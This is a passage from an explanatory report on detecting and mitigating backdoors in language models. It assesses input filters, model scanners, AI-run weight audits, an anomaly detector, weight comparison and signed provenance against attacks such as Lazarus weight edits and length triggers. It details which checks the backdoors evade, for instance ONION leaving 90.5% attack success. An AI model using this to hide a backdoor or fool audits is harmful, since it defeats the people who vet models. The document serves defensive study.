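| Image defence | Use on language models | Main difficulty |
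|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures, activation clustering | Filter the training text | Web text has no class labels, and the defender needs the data |
| Neural Cleanse | Search for trigger words | Words are discrete, and free text has no fixed target class |
| STRIP | Mix unrelated text into the input | The added text can itself change the trigger |
| Fine-pruning, Neural Attention Distillation | Prune or retrain the model | Retraining on clean text may not work on large models |

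Missing labels are a problem for image models too. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) points out that many defences need class labels, which CLIP's training data don't have. If the attacker poisons a labelled fine-tuning dataset, the defender can still filter it class by class. Lazarus doesn't change the training data, so no data filter can find it.

Wen and colleagues tested two input defences against the length trigger. One of them, ONION, deletes words that seem out of place. Even at its strictest setting, the attack success rate was still 90.5%. The rate fell slightly because deleting words made some inputs too short to trigger the backdoor.

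STRIP's results depended on the length of the input. STRIP adds about 60 tokens of other text to each copy, and the backdoor activated at 90. Inputs of 65 to 70 tokens easily crossed that threshold, and their average entropy fell to 0.01, compared with 0.79 for a clean model. For inputs of 25 to 34 tokens, the backdoored and clean models had almost the same entropy. STRIP was setting off the backdoor in inputs that hadn't triggered it on their own, much as added noise can activate a noise trigger. A defender who suspects a length trigger could use this effect by giving the model the same content at different lengths and looking for sudden changes.

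Fine-pruning looks like a natural defence against Lazarus because it removes neurons that are inactive on clean data. Zeng and colleagues mention the similarity but don't report whether pruning removes the command.

### Scanning a finished language model

BAIT, a scanner for language models, searches for an output that the model is unusually likely to produce and doesn't need to find the trigger. When Wen and colleagues ran it on models with a length trigger, it either found nothing or returned unrelated text.

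Zeng and colleagues looked for traces of Lazarus edits in model weights. They collected 114 edited models and 103 unedited public models, then had two AI systems inspect each one separately. The systems could run each model and examine its weights, but they didn't have the original model for comparison.

| Auditor | Model inspected | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
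| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unedited | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Unedited | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

Warnings from either auditor were usually correct. But Astra never classified a model as clean, and about a third of the models that Opus 5.5 classified as clean had a backdoor.

They also built an automatic detector that looks for neurons with unusually large or small weights, or with weights that point towards one token. It found 32 of 35 edited models (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 unedited ones (9.7%). With so few unedited models, the actual false alarm rate could be between about 2% and 26%.

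Even a false-positive rate of 9.7% would be a problem for a website that hosts many models. Suppose 100 of 100,000 models have such a backdoor. The detector would find about 91 of them but also flag nearly 9,700 clean models, so fewer than one in 100 warnings would be correct. The detector would still narrow the search, since closer inspection could start with the flagged models.

The edited models in the test also came from the same three base models and the same attack method as those used to build the detector. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only this family of edits. The results therefore don't show whether the detector would find a backdoor learned from poisoned data. Training may spread such a backdoor over many more weights.

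### Comparing with the original

A defender who has the original model can look for a Lazarus edit by subtracting the original weights from those of the suspect copy. A Lazarus edit makes large changes to a few neurons, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers behind Lazarus, says in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that reliable detection requires this comparison.

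Comparing a model with the original is less useful against BadBone, because the attacker retrains the whole model and can describe the changes as fine-tuning. It doesn't help at all if the original was trained on poisoned data, since the original then contains the backdoor too.

The defender also has to know which model is the original. A signed record can state where a model came from and how its developers changed it, and its cryptographic signature identifies the signer and lets the recipient detect later changes. This would address the missing checksums that Gu and colleagues found in 2017. But a signature does not show that the model is safe, because an employee could edit the weights before signing.

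Since no scan can rule out a backdoor, Microsoft also recommends limiting the damage an agent can do. Companies can give agents only the permissions they need, run their code in isolation, restrict network access and require a person to approve important actions. These measures work the same way whether the backdoor came from poisoned data or edited weights.

### Attacks outside research

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real poisoning attack on a web-scale dataset. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus and that there is no record of BadBone in deployed systems. Zeng and colleagues describe a public demonstration in 2023 in which researchers edited a language model to state a falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The edited model still performed normally on standard tests.

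These statements cover only particular techniques and, for web-scale poisoning, the period up to 2023. They don't rule out attacks that nobody has noticed or made public.
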